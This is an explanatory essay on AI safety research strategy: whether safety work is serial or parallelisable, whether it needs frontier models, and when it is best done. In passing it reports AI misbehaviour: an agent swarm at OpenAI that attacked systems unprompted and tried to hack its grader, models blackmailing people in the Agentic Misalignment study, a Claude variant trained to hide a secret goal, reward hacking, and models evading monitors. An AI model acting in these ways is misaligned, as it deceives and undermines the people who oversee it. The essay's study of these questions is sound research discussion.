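Researchers whose work makes AI systems more capable sometimes defend it as good on balance because it advances safety more than capability. In *Dual-useness is a ratio*, the programmer Jim Babcock (2023) applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Babcock considers RLHF both a safety method and a capability method, and asks how much safety it adds relative to the time it uses up. He thinks the ratio is too low, because RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. He also expects many people who join AI companies to work on safety to look for a project with a good ratio, fail, and settle for one they can barely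 defend to their friends.

The ratio is a sensible guide if all safety progress is interchangeable. Suppose safety research needs another 100 units of progress and produces one a month, while capability research needs 200 and produces two a month. Both would finish in 100 months. A paper that adds two units of safety progress and one of capability progress would make safety research finish first.

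In Soares's model, though, one kind of safety progress cannot replace another. A paper might complete ten person-years of safety research that could have been divided among many people, and bring AGI forward by a month. The research that more people cannot speed up would still take just as long, and there would be a month less to finish it. This would be true even if the paper completed a hundred person-years of work. Soares therefore rejects the argument that research is worthwhile if it advances safety more than capabilities, and thinks that most research defended this way does more harm than good.

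A better test is whether the research makes the slowest part of safety research finish sooner by more time than it makes AGI arrive sooner. Research that finishes the slowest part a year sooner and makes AGI arrive six months sooner passes. The test is hard to pass when several slow parts run in parallel. If a researcher shortens one of Soares's four pieces to 20 years, the other three still take 25.

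The test also depends on how capability research divides. One reader pointed out that it presumably has serial and parallelisable parts too. If a safety researcher's results speed up only the parallelisable part, and the serial part is what delays AGI, then the results don't bring AGI any sooner. The reader guessed that Soares sees few serial steps left before AGI. Yudkowsky had similarly assumed that builders of unfriendly AI could work on many pieces at once. Capability research may not divide so easily. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that training runs consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More computing power allows more runs at once, but shortening each run requires new technology, such as faster chips.

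Soares is more favourable to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are, than to other safety research that might also advance capability. More of this work has to be done in sequence, and the people who do it rarely publish record-breaking models. He admits that if this research did advance capability, it could bring AGI much closer than most mainstream discoveries do, because somebody else would soon have made those anyway. He also guesses that it won't succeed, and does not want everyone to work on it.

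Soares gives a similar answer to capability researchers who promise to stop just short of AGI, when many more talented people will want to work on safety. He expects only a few years to remain at that point, because several groups will be making the same discoveries, many of the key insights will already be public, and companies are bad at protecting the rest. If 10,000 people did join for five years, they would supply 50,000 person-years, 50 times what the toy model requires, but any long piece of research they started on arrival would be only a fifth complete.

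### Why theory might be serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that research is more parallelisable the closer it is to the behaviour of existing systems, because many people can make observations at the same time. His clearest example is a large staff using good tools to look inside the first artificial mind and study how it thinks. Research is more serial when it depends on finding the right concepts, such as an account of what it means for a machine to have a goal. He finds it hard to imagine anyone developing general relativity, or rebuilding algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without somebody withdrawing for several years to rework the ideas.

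He also thinks some fields have to wait for a new generation. Older researchers develop techniques around slightly wrong concepts. Their students learn the techniques, but are young enough to see the problem differently and replace the concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, a rush of people in the last five years before AGI will come too late.

Quantum mechanics fits this description fairly well. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists spent 25 years adapting older theories before Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, found a new one. But a long wait doesn't prove that the work was serial. If a lone researcher has a 4% chance each year of finding the idea a field needs, the average wait is 25 years. With ten researchers whose chances are independent, it is about three years. So a long wait can occur because a small field needs luck or because it needs a new generation of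 researchers, and hiring would help only in the first case. The new people would also have to think differently from one another. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Institutions can make serial work more parallel. Another reader of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* gave peer review as an example, and thought such institutions had helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. If so, adding people to safety research would help almost as much as if the work could be divided freely among them.

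In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace (2013) argued that economic growth should help work that is hard to divide, although Yudkowsky had considered growth bad for safety research. When the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life, so one researcher can do in sequence work that would otherwise take several people, each starting from ignorance. Even robotic cars and better coffee lids give a researcher more hours to think. Grace's argument works for steps that consist of effort, such as calculations and experiments, but less well for steps that consist of waiting for a new generation of researchers to rethink a problem, unless AI systems can do the rethinking instead. She also acknowledges that growth might speed up other activities without speeding up thought.

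### Engineering under pressure

Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. One reader called such work almost uniquely serial and thought engineering was much easier to divide among people, citing the pace of technological progress in wartime.

The United States sped up its research in the Second World War by pursuing many options at once. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the country's wartime research, did this. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium isotopes would work on a large scale, so the Office paid for several. It supported efforts both to make synthetic penicillin and to produce more of the natural kind. In its malaria programme, it distributed thousands of candidate compounds among researchers so that they covered the possibilities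 without too much duplication. The Office didn't have to wait for one method to fail before trying the next, although this did not make any single method faster.

However, the Office concentrated on applied research. Its leaders believed that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and they worked with the knowledge they had. Gross and Sampat see the same pattern in the COVID-19 vaccines, which drew on existing knowledge of mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. According to the magazine The New Atlantis (2015), most of the iconic technologies of the First World War were adapted from peacetime civilian ones.

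A wartime project can succeed even when the basic science is recent. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The wartime record is therefore encouraging if the basic discoveries behind a safe AGI already exist or are close, but we can learn little from it about how to speed up those discoveries if they are still far off.

Soares's defenders think those discoveries are missing. They argue that a field has to pass from philosophy to mathematics before it can make good use of thousands of engineers. For centuries, philosophers asked how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that causes can sometimes be inferred from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. The step from philosophy to mathematics is easy to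 get wrong. Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting new data from old, has subtle gaps, though some experts believed it completely solved the problem of learning from experience. Soares's defenders think alignment is still largely at the philosophical stage because nobody can say, even in principle, what a solution would involve, so a large engineering staff would have nothing definite to build.

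Yet engineers have often succeeded without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and companies have built today's language models without a settled theory of intelligence. One of Soares's readers suggested that a craft of alignment might be enough, by which they meant a set of methods that work on systems within a certain range of capability. Developers could use the systems they know how to align to help extend the craft to more capable ones, but they would have to avoid building any system the craft did not yet cover.

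If this works, nobody has to complete the pieces that take 25 years before the first AGI, but extending the craft still takes time. Suppose it takes a year to extend it to each new generation of systems. Developers keep up if a generation arrives every 18 months, but they fall behind if generations start to arrive every nine months. Hiring more people then helps only if the year's work can be divided among them.

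Yudkowsky has written that he would accept an AGI that carried out a decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that current methods can meet even this standard. So the dispute about craft is not really about whether safety requires proof. A craft of alignment, like aviation, could improve through its failures only if people survive them.

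### How long the longest sequence is

Soares chose the figure of 25 years for the toy model rather than deriving it from data, and he thought it was fast for the kind of conceptual change he had in mind. If the long pieces took only five years, people who expected AGI in 26 years could wait 21 years before starting them, and losing two of those years would do little harm.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He accepts that a long series of stages is a reason to begin early, but he is less certain of this than of the other considerations he weighs, such as the risk of working on the wrong problem. He does not know how far ahead the work needs to start, and says examples from business suggest a couple of years at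 most. If that holds for safety research, nearly all of it could wait another two decades in Soares's example.

Neither comparison is very close. Companies usually know what they are trying to build, so business examples probably understate how long it takes to find new concepts. Soares chose some of the deepest conceptual changes in the history of science, so his examples probably overstate it. Someone who can't decide between the two figures should still want work to start now on any piece that might take a long time, because starting a two-year piece too early wastes some effort, but nobody can recover the time lost by starting a 25-year piece too late. Starting early also takes few people in the toy model, where the four long pieces occupy only four people at a time.

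In practice, nobody has a list of the four pieces. One reader objected that prioritising serial work assumes somebody can identify it and assign people to it, and that identifying it may depend on the results of parallelisable research. Interpretability, for example, looks parallelisable because many people can examine different parts of a model, but they may first have to find the right way to describe what happens inside it, which could take several sequential steps. A theory that looks fundamental may turn out to answer the wrong question. The field could hedge by pursuing several candidate theories at once, as the wartime Office did with uranium. It would then need many more than four people, though still far fewer than the parallelisable work requires.

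Economists can't yet supply the missing numbers. Trammell points out that standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He finds this implausible. A robot factory could hire any number of today's engineers and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the number of people who can usefully work at once, but how quickly they do so has "barely been studied".

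He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring what each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show when extra researchers start to duplicate one another's work. We would probably learn more about engineering than about theory, because the agents would know from the start what counts as an improvement.

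### Research that outlasts the takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. People who expect a slow takeoff tend to worry less about serial time. They can argue that almost all safety research will happen during takeoff, when far more people will be working on it, and that anything done today will add very little to the total.

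Byrnes replies that nobody knows how long the research will take, so even a long takeoff may be too short. If the research consists of steps that must be done in order and take 11 years in total, starting at the beginning of a ten-year takeoff would be too late, even with a hundred thousand researchers. A few people could prevent this by completing the first year's step beforehand, even though they would do a negligible share of the total work.

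Byrnes adds that once someone finds a safe method, everyone with a supercomputer still has to understand and apply it. Some correct ideas take decades to win acceptance. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists did not agree until the 1960s. Mathematicians, by contrast, often accept a new proof within months. Another participant in a discussion with Byrnes gave the example of bias in machine learning, which had become a near-consensus concern in about five years. Byrnes thought that this cause had been unusually popular in universities and technology companies from the start. Even so, it had not produced rules as settled as those for building bridges, and he thinks AGI safety needs rules that settled.

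If the research takes four years and adoption takes another three, a five-year takeoff is two years too short. Adoption could be quicker than it was in geology, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a government could require them to use a method before every expert was convinced. But some findings would require much more than a change of method. Byrnes imagines a proof that nobody can make AGI safe with current approaches, which would leave a global ban on such research as the only option. Governments would need years to negotiate a ban, so the proof would be far more useful today than in five years, however slow the takeoff.

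## Whether safety research needs capable models to study

Nobody could have tested how chatbots respond to requests for bomb-making instructions before chatbots existed. If most safety research depends on capable models in this way, researchers can do little of it before those models are built. If most of it needs only mathematics or older models, they could keep making progress for years without any advance in capabilities.

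The capability-enabled hypothesis is that progress in capability drives progress in safety, because many problems and methods appear only once models are capable enough. This hypothesis is the main support for the parallel scenario. The capability-independent hypothesis is that the two are largely separate, because researchers can learn most of what they need from theory and weaker models, while more capable models bring new dangers and do little to help safety research. People argue mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, because building them also brings AGI closer.

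### The case for studying capable systems

It is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it works. An engineer in 1900 who wanted to make air travel safe could not have known that repeated changes in cabin pressure would tear apart two Comet airliners in 1954. Engineers had studied metal fatigue in railway axles since the nineteenth century, which gave them part of the theory, but they had to build pressurised jets and examine the wreckage of two of them to learn where the cracks would start.

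Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. Some dangers, such as successful deception, may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, so it must be capable enough to understand them. Researchers also need to see how safety methods perform as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of this could come only from working with them.

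Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in July 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by experiments on frontier models. For one such experiment, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, was then working on a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception. Kaplan thought it might, because simple deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, the team might just not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. To settle the question, they needed to experiment on a model capable of keeping a secret.

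Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise. He also wanted to release weaker systems first, so that people could learn from them and face fewer situations where they had only one chance to get things right.

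Both companies sell the models they say safety research needs, and Vox wrote that Anthropic's argument for raising billions of dollars could look self-serving. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on frontier models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A company can reduce this risk by studying a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. But according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and a race began anyway.

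### Why Yudkowsky disagreed

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that progress in AI capabilities was "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment, and even of progress in understanding what happens inside the models. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He therefore thought a proposed six-month pause was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

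Yudkowsky did not think experiments on weak systems would be enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that solving only safe, weak versions of the problem won't protect people from the dangerous version, and that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. He therefore agrees with Anthropic that the worst dangers may appear only in capable systems, but they disagree about whether anyone can study such a system and survive its failures.

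Suppose we could measure capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a tendency to deceive people first shows at level 60 and becomes catastrophic at level 80. Developers who advance five levels a year have four years to study and correct the fault, while those who advance 20 levels a year have one. If the fault first shows at level 80, they have no time, whatever their speed. Learning from capable systems works only if the gap between the two levels is wide enough, and Yudkowsky in effect argues that for the most important faults there is hardly any gap.

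Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Years of encouraging experiments would then give false reassurance. The forum essay *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* adds that many safeguards work when each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the last, but fail once an AI rapidly improves itself. Even if there is a wide gap in capability between models worth studying and dangerous ones, researchers will have little time to use it if developers cross it in weeks.

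### What the companies say now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that safety research needs capable models, but now uses this as a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so in his view studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for this research, and thinks that an extra year or two of it before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

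One of Amodei's reasons is a recent incident at OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Researchers could hardly have observed this in the models of 2023. The damage was minimal, so this is also an example of a fault appearing before it became catastrophic. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

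OpenAI has also become more cautious. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a search for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) reports that models have become harder to monitor as their capability has grown. It proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and says that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

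The comparison with bacteria weakens the case for early research less than Amodei suggests. Biologists worked out the genetic code, which is almost identical in humans, largely by studying bacteria, but they learned nothing about emotions such as jealousy from that work. Similarly, an old model may be good enough for studying how neural networks store information but useless for studying how an agent behaves when it suspects someone is testing it.

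### A study of 521 contributions

A 2026 study compares the two hypotheses with the published record. It covers 521 papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored how far the central result of each depended on frontier capability, using the text, the publication date, the models in the experiments and information about the most capable model of the time. It found too little evidence to judge 44 of them, which left 477.

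| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also gave the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The main result needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Of the contributions, 64.4% scored 1 or 2, meaning they were made without frontier models. To score 4, a contribution had to use a frontier model, and there had to be evidence that a weaker one would not have been enough.

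*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) scored 1. It defines a score like the cleaning robot's as hackable if the robot can change its behaviour in a way that raises the score but makes the true result worse. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and small calculated examples, so it did not require any AI model.

*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) scored 4. OpenAI taught o1, then one of the most capable models, to reason about written safety rules before answering. This method builds specific rules into the model, whereas other methods give it only goals or examples, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*. The paper reports that o1 became safer when it had more computing power for reasoning, a result that required a model able to reason at length.

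Frontier models do not stay at the frontier for long, though, so research that only a few companies can do one year may be open to many university groups the next. In 2025, for example, Huang and colleagues could already train a 32-billion-parameter model to reason before refusing harmful requests.

The most cited papers depended more on capable models than the contributions did overall. The table compares all 477 contributions with the 96 that were in the top quarter for citations per year. It also compares work involving frontier AI companies with other work.

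| | All | Most cited | Frontier companies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier model needed (1–2) | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| Helped by stronger models (3) | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Frontier model needed (4) | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Nearly half of the safety research published by even the companies with the best access did not need a frontier model. The 6.1% for the companies represents only nine papers, and the 1.1% for everyone else represents three.

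The differences between subfields are larger. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. By contrast, 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3, since researchers who test the newest models' behavior benefit from having those models. Control and monitoring had the largest share at score 4, at 8.9%. Researchers in that subfield look for ways to supervise a model that may be working against them, and these methods are hard to test on a model too weak to get around any supervision. Theorists can therefore start long before AGI, while people who design supervision may have to repeat part of their work on each new generation of models.

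The scores are rough. The author labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on only five. On each of the other five, one gave a 2 and the other a 3, and the model gave the higher score on four. The author also had the model score 100 papers with instructions that favoured each hypothesis in turn. Only 5% of the papers scored 4 even when the instructions favoured the capability-enabled hypothesis. The share of published work that needed a frontier model is therefore probably small, but the 32.9% at score 3 may be several percentage points too high.

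### Old models were once new

A paper that needed no frontier model may still have needed years of capability research. For example, a 2024 paper on training models to withstand attacks that their developers had not foreseen scored 2. It used three models, including Llama-2-7B-chat, which was well below the frontier by then but did not exist before 2023, so nobody could have run that experiment in 2015. Of the contributions, 12.4% involved no experiments on AI models, so up to 87.6% relied on earlier capability research. The share that relied on recent capability research is between 2.7% and 87.6%, and the study's data can't narrow that range.

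A model below the frontier may still be close to it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave AI agents an opportunity to blackmail someone in a fictional company. The study gives *Agentic Misalignment* a 3 because weaker models also showed the behaviour, including DeepSeek-R1, which blackmailed someone in 79% of the main trials. But DeepSeek had released R1 only five months before the paper came out. If capability research had stopped two years earlier, the researchers would not have had R1 either.

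The study is more informative about a pause that starts now, because existing models would remain available. All 13 contributions that scored 4 used models that already existed. A pause in 2023 would have prevented the work on o1, but a pause that began on the day OpenAI finished o1 would not have. In a pause, safety researchers would lose the experiments that later models would have allowed. They would lose little at first, and more as they ran out of questions that existing models could answer. The study's author thinks the results are consistent with a backlog of research that needs time more than it needs better models. That seems likely for interpretability, where most work has used older models.

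The trend over time supports one part of Amodei's argument, that new models make new kinds of safety research possible. Among contributions from 2019 to 2022, 88.0% scored 1 or 2. The share dropped to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had arrived, and then hardly changed up to 2025. But the drop came in 2023, when Amodei thinks extra time would have been of little use. With two more years on the models of 2023, researchers could have done much of the interpretability research they later published, though they could not have studied swarms of agents.

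The record can't show how much research needed models that nobody had built, because that research does not exist. If some form of deception appears only in systems close to human level, no paper from 2019 to 2025 could have studied it, so the study's results would be the same whether such dangers are common or absent. This is the most serious gap in the evidence against the capability-enabled hypothesis. The study also omits unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is likely to be highest. Researchers elsewhere often have no access to unreleased models, so they choose questions they can answer without them.

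Citation counts don't measure how much a paper will matter for AGI. They favour older papers and popular subfields, and databases often miss blog posts. Frontier companies took part in 36.3% of the contributions whose origin was known, but 52.0% of the most cited ones. That may be because they do better work, because better models lead to more interesting results, or because more people read what famous companies publish. Future research may also differ from past research. If the main remaining task is to supervise systems that are nearly as capable as people, the 8.9% for control and monitoring is a better guide than the 2.7% for the whole field, though that figure comes from much weaker systems.

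### Whether models become safer as they become more capable

Altman's remark that safety and capability are correlated also suggests that capability research might make models safer even without separate safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing* for many of the tests developers use to measure safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.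 A higher result on a safety test always means a safer model.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
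| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. A model's score on a test of common misconceptions therefore predicts its general capability about as well as a student's score on one of these sections predicts their score on the other. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. They call it safetywashing when people present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

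The result can depend on how researchers define a safety property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gets 90% right and always reports 90%. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, also penalises wrong answers. A simple version that only counts answers as right or wrong gives the first model 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). The second model looks safer although it is no better at judging its own limits. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

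These correlations do not prove that capability causes the change in safety. A developer who can afford a larger model can also afford more safety training, and the models differed in many other ways. The tests also left out the dangers that worry Yudkowsky most, such as an AI that hides its goals. Later evidence suggests that some safety properties still get worse as capability rises. For example, the reasoning training that Huang and colleagues studied made a model more capable but also more willing to answer harmful questions. OpenAI also reports that more capable models are harder to monitor, but it gives no figures.

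Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will persist or get worse, which also helps to decide what is urgent. Someone who spends a year training models not to repeat common misconceptions may find that the next generation would have avoided them anyway. Work on flattery or dangerous knowledge is harder to postpone, because these problems are likely to be worse in each new generation. But a high correlation between capability and safety scores is not enough to justify waiting, because models may do better on a safety test every year and still not be safe enough by the time people depend on them.

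## Whether the same work is worth more now or later

A researcher might achieve more by doing a piece of safety work in five years than by doing it today, because people will know better by then what needs doing. In his 2014 essay, Ord weighed this against the reasons for starting early. He was writing about existential risk (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), with AI as his main example.

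### Ord's case for postponing direct research

Ord's main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. Some of that time would be wasted if AI turned out not to be the greatest risk, if self-improvement was not the most dangerous part of AI, if ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or if policy mattered more than technical research.

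The discount grows quickly when work depends on several guesses. Suppose the ten years of work are useful only if four guesses are all right. If each has a 50% chance today, the chance that all four are right is about 6%. If someone who waits can get each guess right 90% of the time, that chance rises to 66%, and the same work is worth about ten times as much.

Other kinds of work are worth more early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can turn to any risk. If it notices after one year rather than ten, it has fewer people to retrain.

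Self-improvement is also worth more when it comes early. Students usually take a degree at the start of a career because they then have the most years left to use it. An organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits for the rest of its existence. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

Resources for research can also grow over time. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster because recruits bring in other recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warned that very rapid growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Growth also levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

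Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He recommended spending more of the next decade on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and more of the decades after that on direct research. Money, political influence and committed supporters are useful whatever the final problem is, so nearsightedness hardly affects them. He accepted some early research, but mainly for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or give a young movement something concrete to show its donors.

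This advice assumed plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and among a group of leading researchers it was 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away.

### The same estimates with less time left

Twelve of those years have passed, and many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did then. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five over five years. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038, with an 80% chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Such AI may come somewhat later than AGI.

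Ord has not revised his factors of a tenth and ten for these dates, but we can estimate how they would change by assuming that both describe a 30-year gap and compound at a steady rate, which works out to about 8% a year. The table gives the value of an hour of work done now relative to an hour of direct research done just before AGI.

| Years until AGI | Direct research now | Growth work now | Growth work compared with direct research |
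|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 times |
| 12 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 6 times |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 1.6 times |

With 12 years left, direct research is worth four times as much as it was with 30 years left, and growth work is worth a quarter as much. The table probably still overstates the value of growth work in the bottom rows. If AGI arrives in three years, a student who starts a four-year doctorate today will not finish it in time, so recruiting that student produces very little. The table may also understate the value of direct research, because people learned much of what AGI might look like in a short time, when large language models became the leading design, rather than at a steady 8% a year.

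Nobody knows which row applies, and Ord's main point is that people should not plan as if they did. If AGI is equally likely to be 3, 12 or 30 years away, growth work is worth 4.6 on average and direct research 0.43, a ratio of nearly 11 to one. This is higher than the ratio for 12 years because growth work is worth so much if AGI is far away. The ratio would be lower if growth levelled off after ten years, which it might.

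Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He once believed there wasn't time to write another. But he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. It would lose more than half its value under Kokotajlo's forecast, which, according to Ord, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

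A long project also has to be better than what the same person could do immediately. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. Suppose an hour of direct work is worth 1.5 times as much today as in five years because so few people are doing it now. A five-year project with an 80% chance of finishing in time would then have to be nearly twice as good as the immediate alternative (1.5 divided by 0.8). Ord thinks long projects are often that much better. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the deadline.

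He concludes that governments and universities prepare too little for AI that arrives early, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for AI that arrives late. There were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what the public wants from regulation.

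This suggests dividing the work by when AGI might arrive. Someone preparing for AGI in 2028 can study current models with fairly little risk of misjudging its design. Someone preparing for 2040 can foresee the design only slightly better than Ord could in 2014, and will usually do better to train people, found organisations or build a research field.

### Work that has to wait for the end

Nearsightedness can also seem to support the more radical conclusion that safety researchers should perhaps want AGI to be close soon, since they will be so much more productive when it is. Byrnes calls the work that people can do only in the last stage "endgame safety", and considers it important and unavoidable. He has said he wouldn't be too surprised if it made up 90% of all useful hours spent on AGI safety.

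Byrnes does not think this is a reason to hurry. Researchers will do the endgame work in a rush just before AGI arrives, whether that is in five years or 50, but the longer timeline gives them another 45 years for the remaining 10%. He compares bringing the endgame forward to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for the same number of years, because they would wake up to the same final rush with less done beforehand.

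One of Byrnes's examples is the first nuclear reactor. Before Enrico Fermi built it, he had the idea of control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. An opponent replied that going from the idea to a working rod was probably more than 99% of the labour. Byrnes thinks AGI safety is in a worse position than Fermi was. He pictures a Fermi who knows of no material that absorbs neutrons and is still testing candidates, while a rival company publishes easier and easier ways to purify uranium. More uranium doesn't help this Fermi, because he already has a problem to work on and only needs time.

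People in the endgame will also have disadvantages that today's researchers don't. Byrnes expects them to be under severe time pressure, because somebody less careful will probably deploy AGI first if they hold back. He thinks delay will be even harder to arrange than it is now, since many powerful groups will think AGI is within reach. A field that hires very quickly also has to take people who know less and need training. He therefore objects to moving money from today's research to the endgame merely because researchers will know more by then.

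A commenter described a case in which hurrying AI development might help safety. In early 2023, perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, was largely focused on safety. If AI systems had begun to do much of the research then, about a third of it might have gone to safety. Two years later, with five more companies competing, the share might be only an eighth. If AI systems do the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of research before AGI, waiting would reduce their safety work by about 2,080 person-years, while a field of 500 people would add only 1,000 in the two extra years.

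The commenter noted that this depends on, among other things, the AI systems doing useful safety research without causing a disaster. The argument also treats an hour of their research as a substitute for an hour of anyone else's, which Byrnes would dispute for conceptual work. But the commenter does identify an assumption in Byrnes's hibernation argument, which is that the endgame is the same whenever it begins. If an earlier endgame would be longer, or would go better for safety, hurrying has a benefit to weigh against the lost years.

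### Faster progress now, slower progress later

While defending a claim in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that an earlier endgame could be longer. The piece considers whether safety researchers do harm when their work also makes AI more useful. If they hold such work back, he argues, people will underestimate what AI can do. Progress will then be slower for a while and more abrupt later, once people see their mistake and rush to catch up. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

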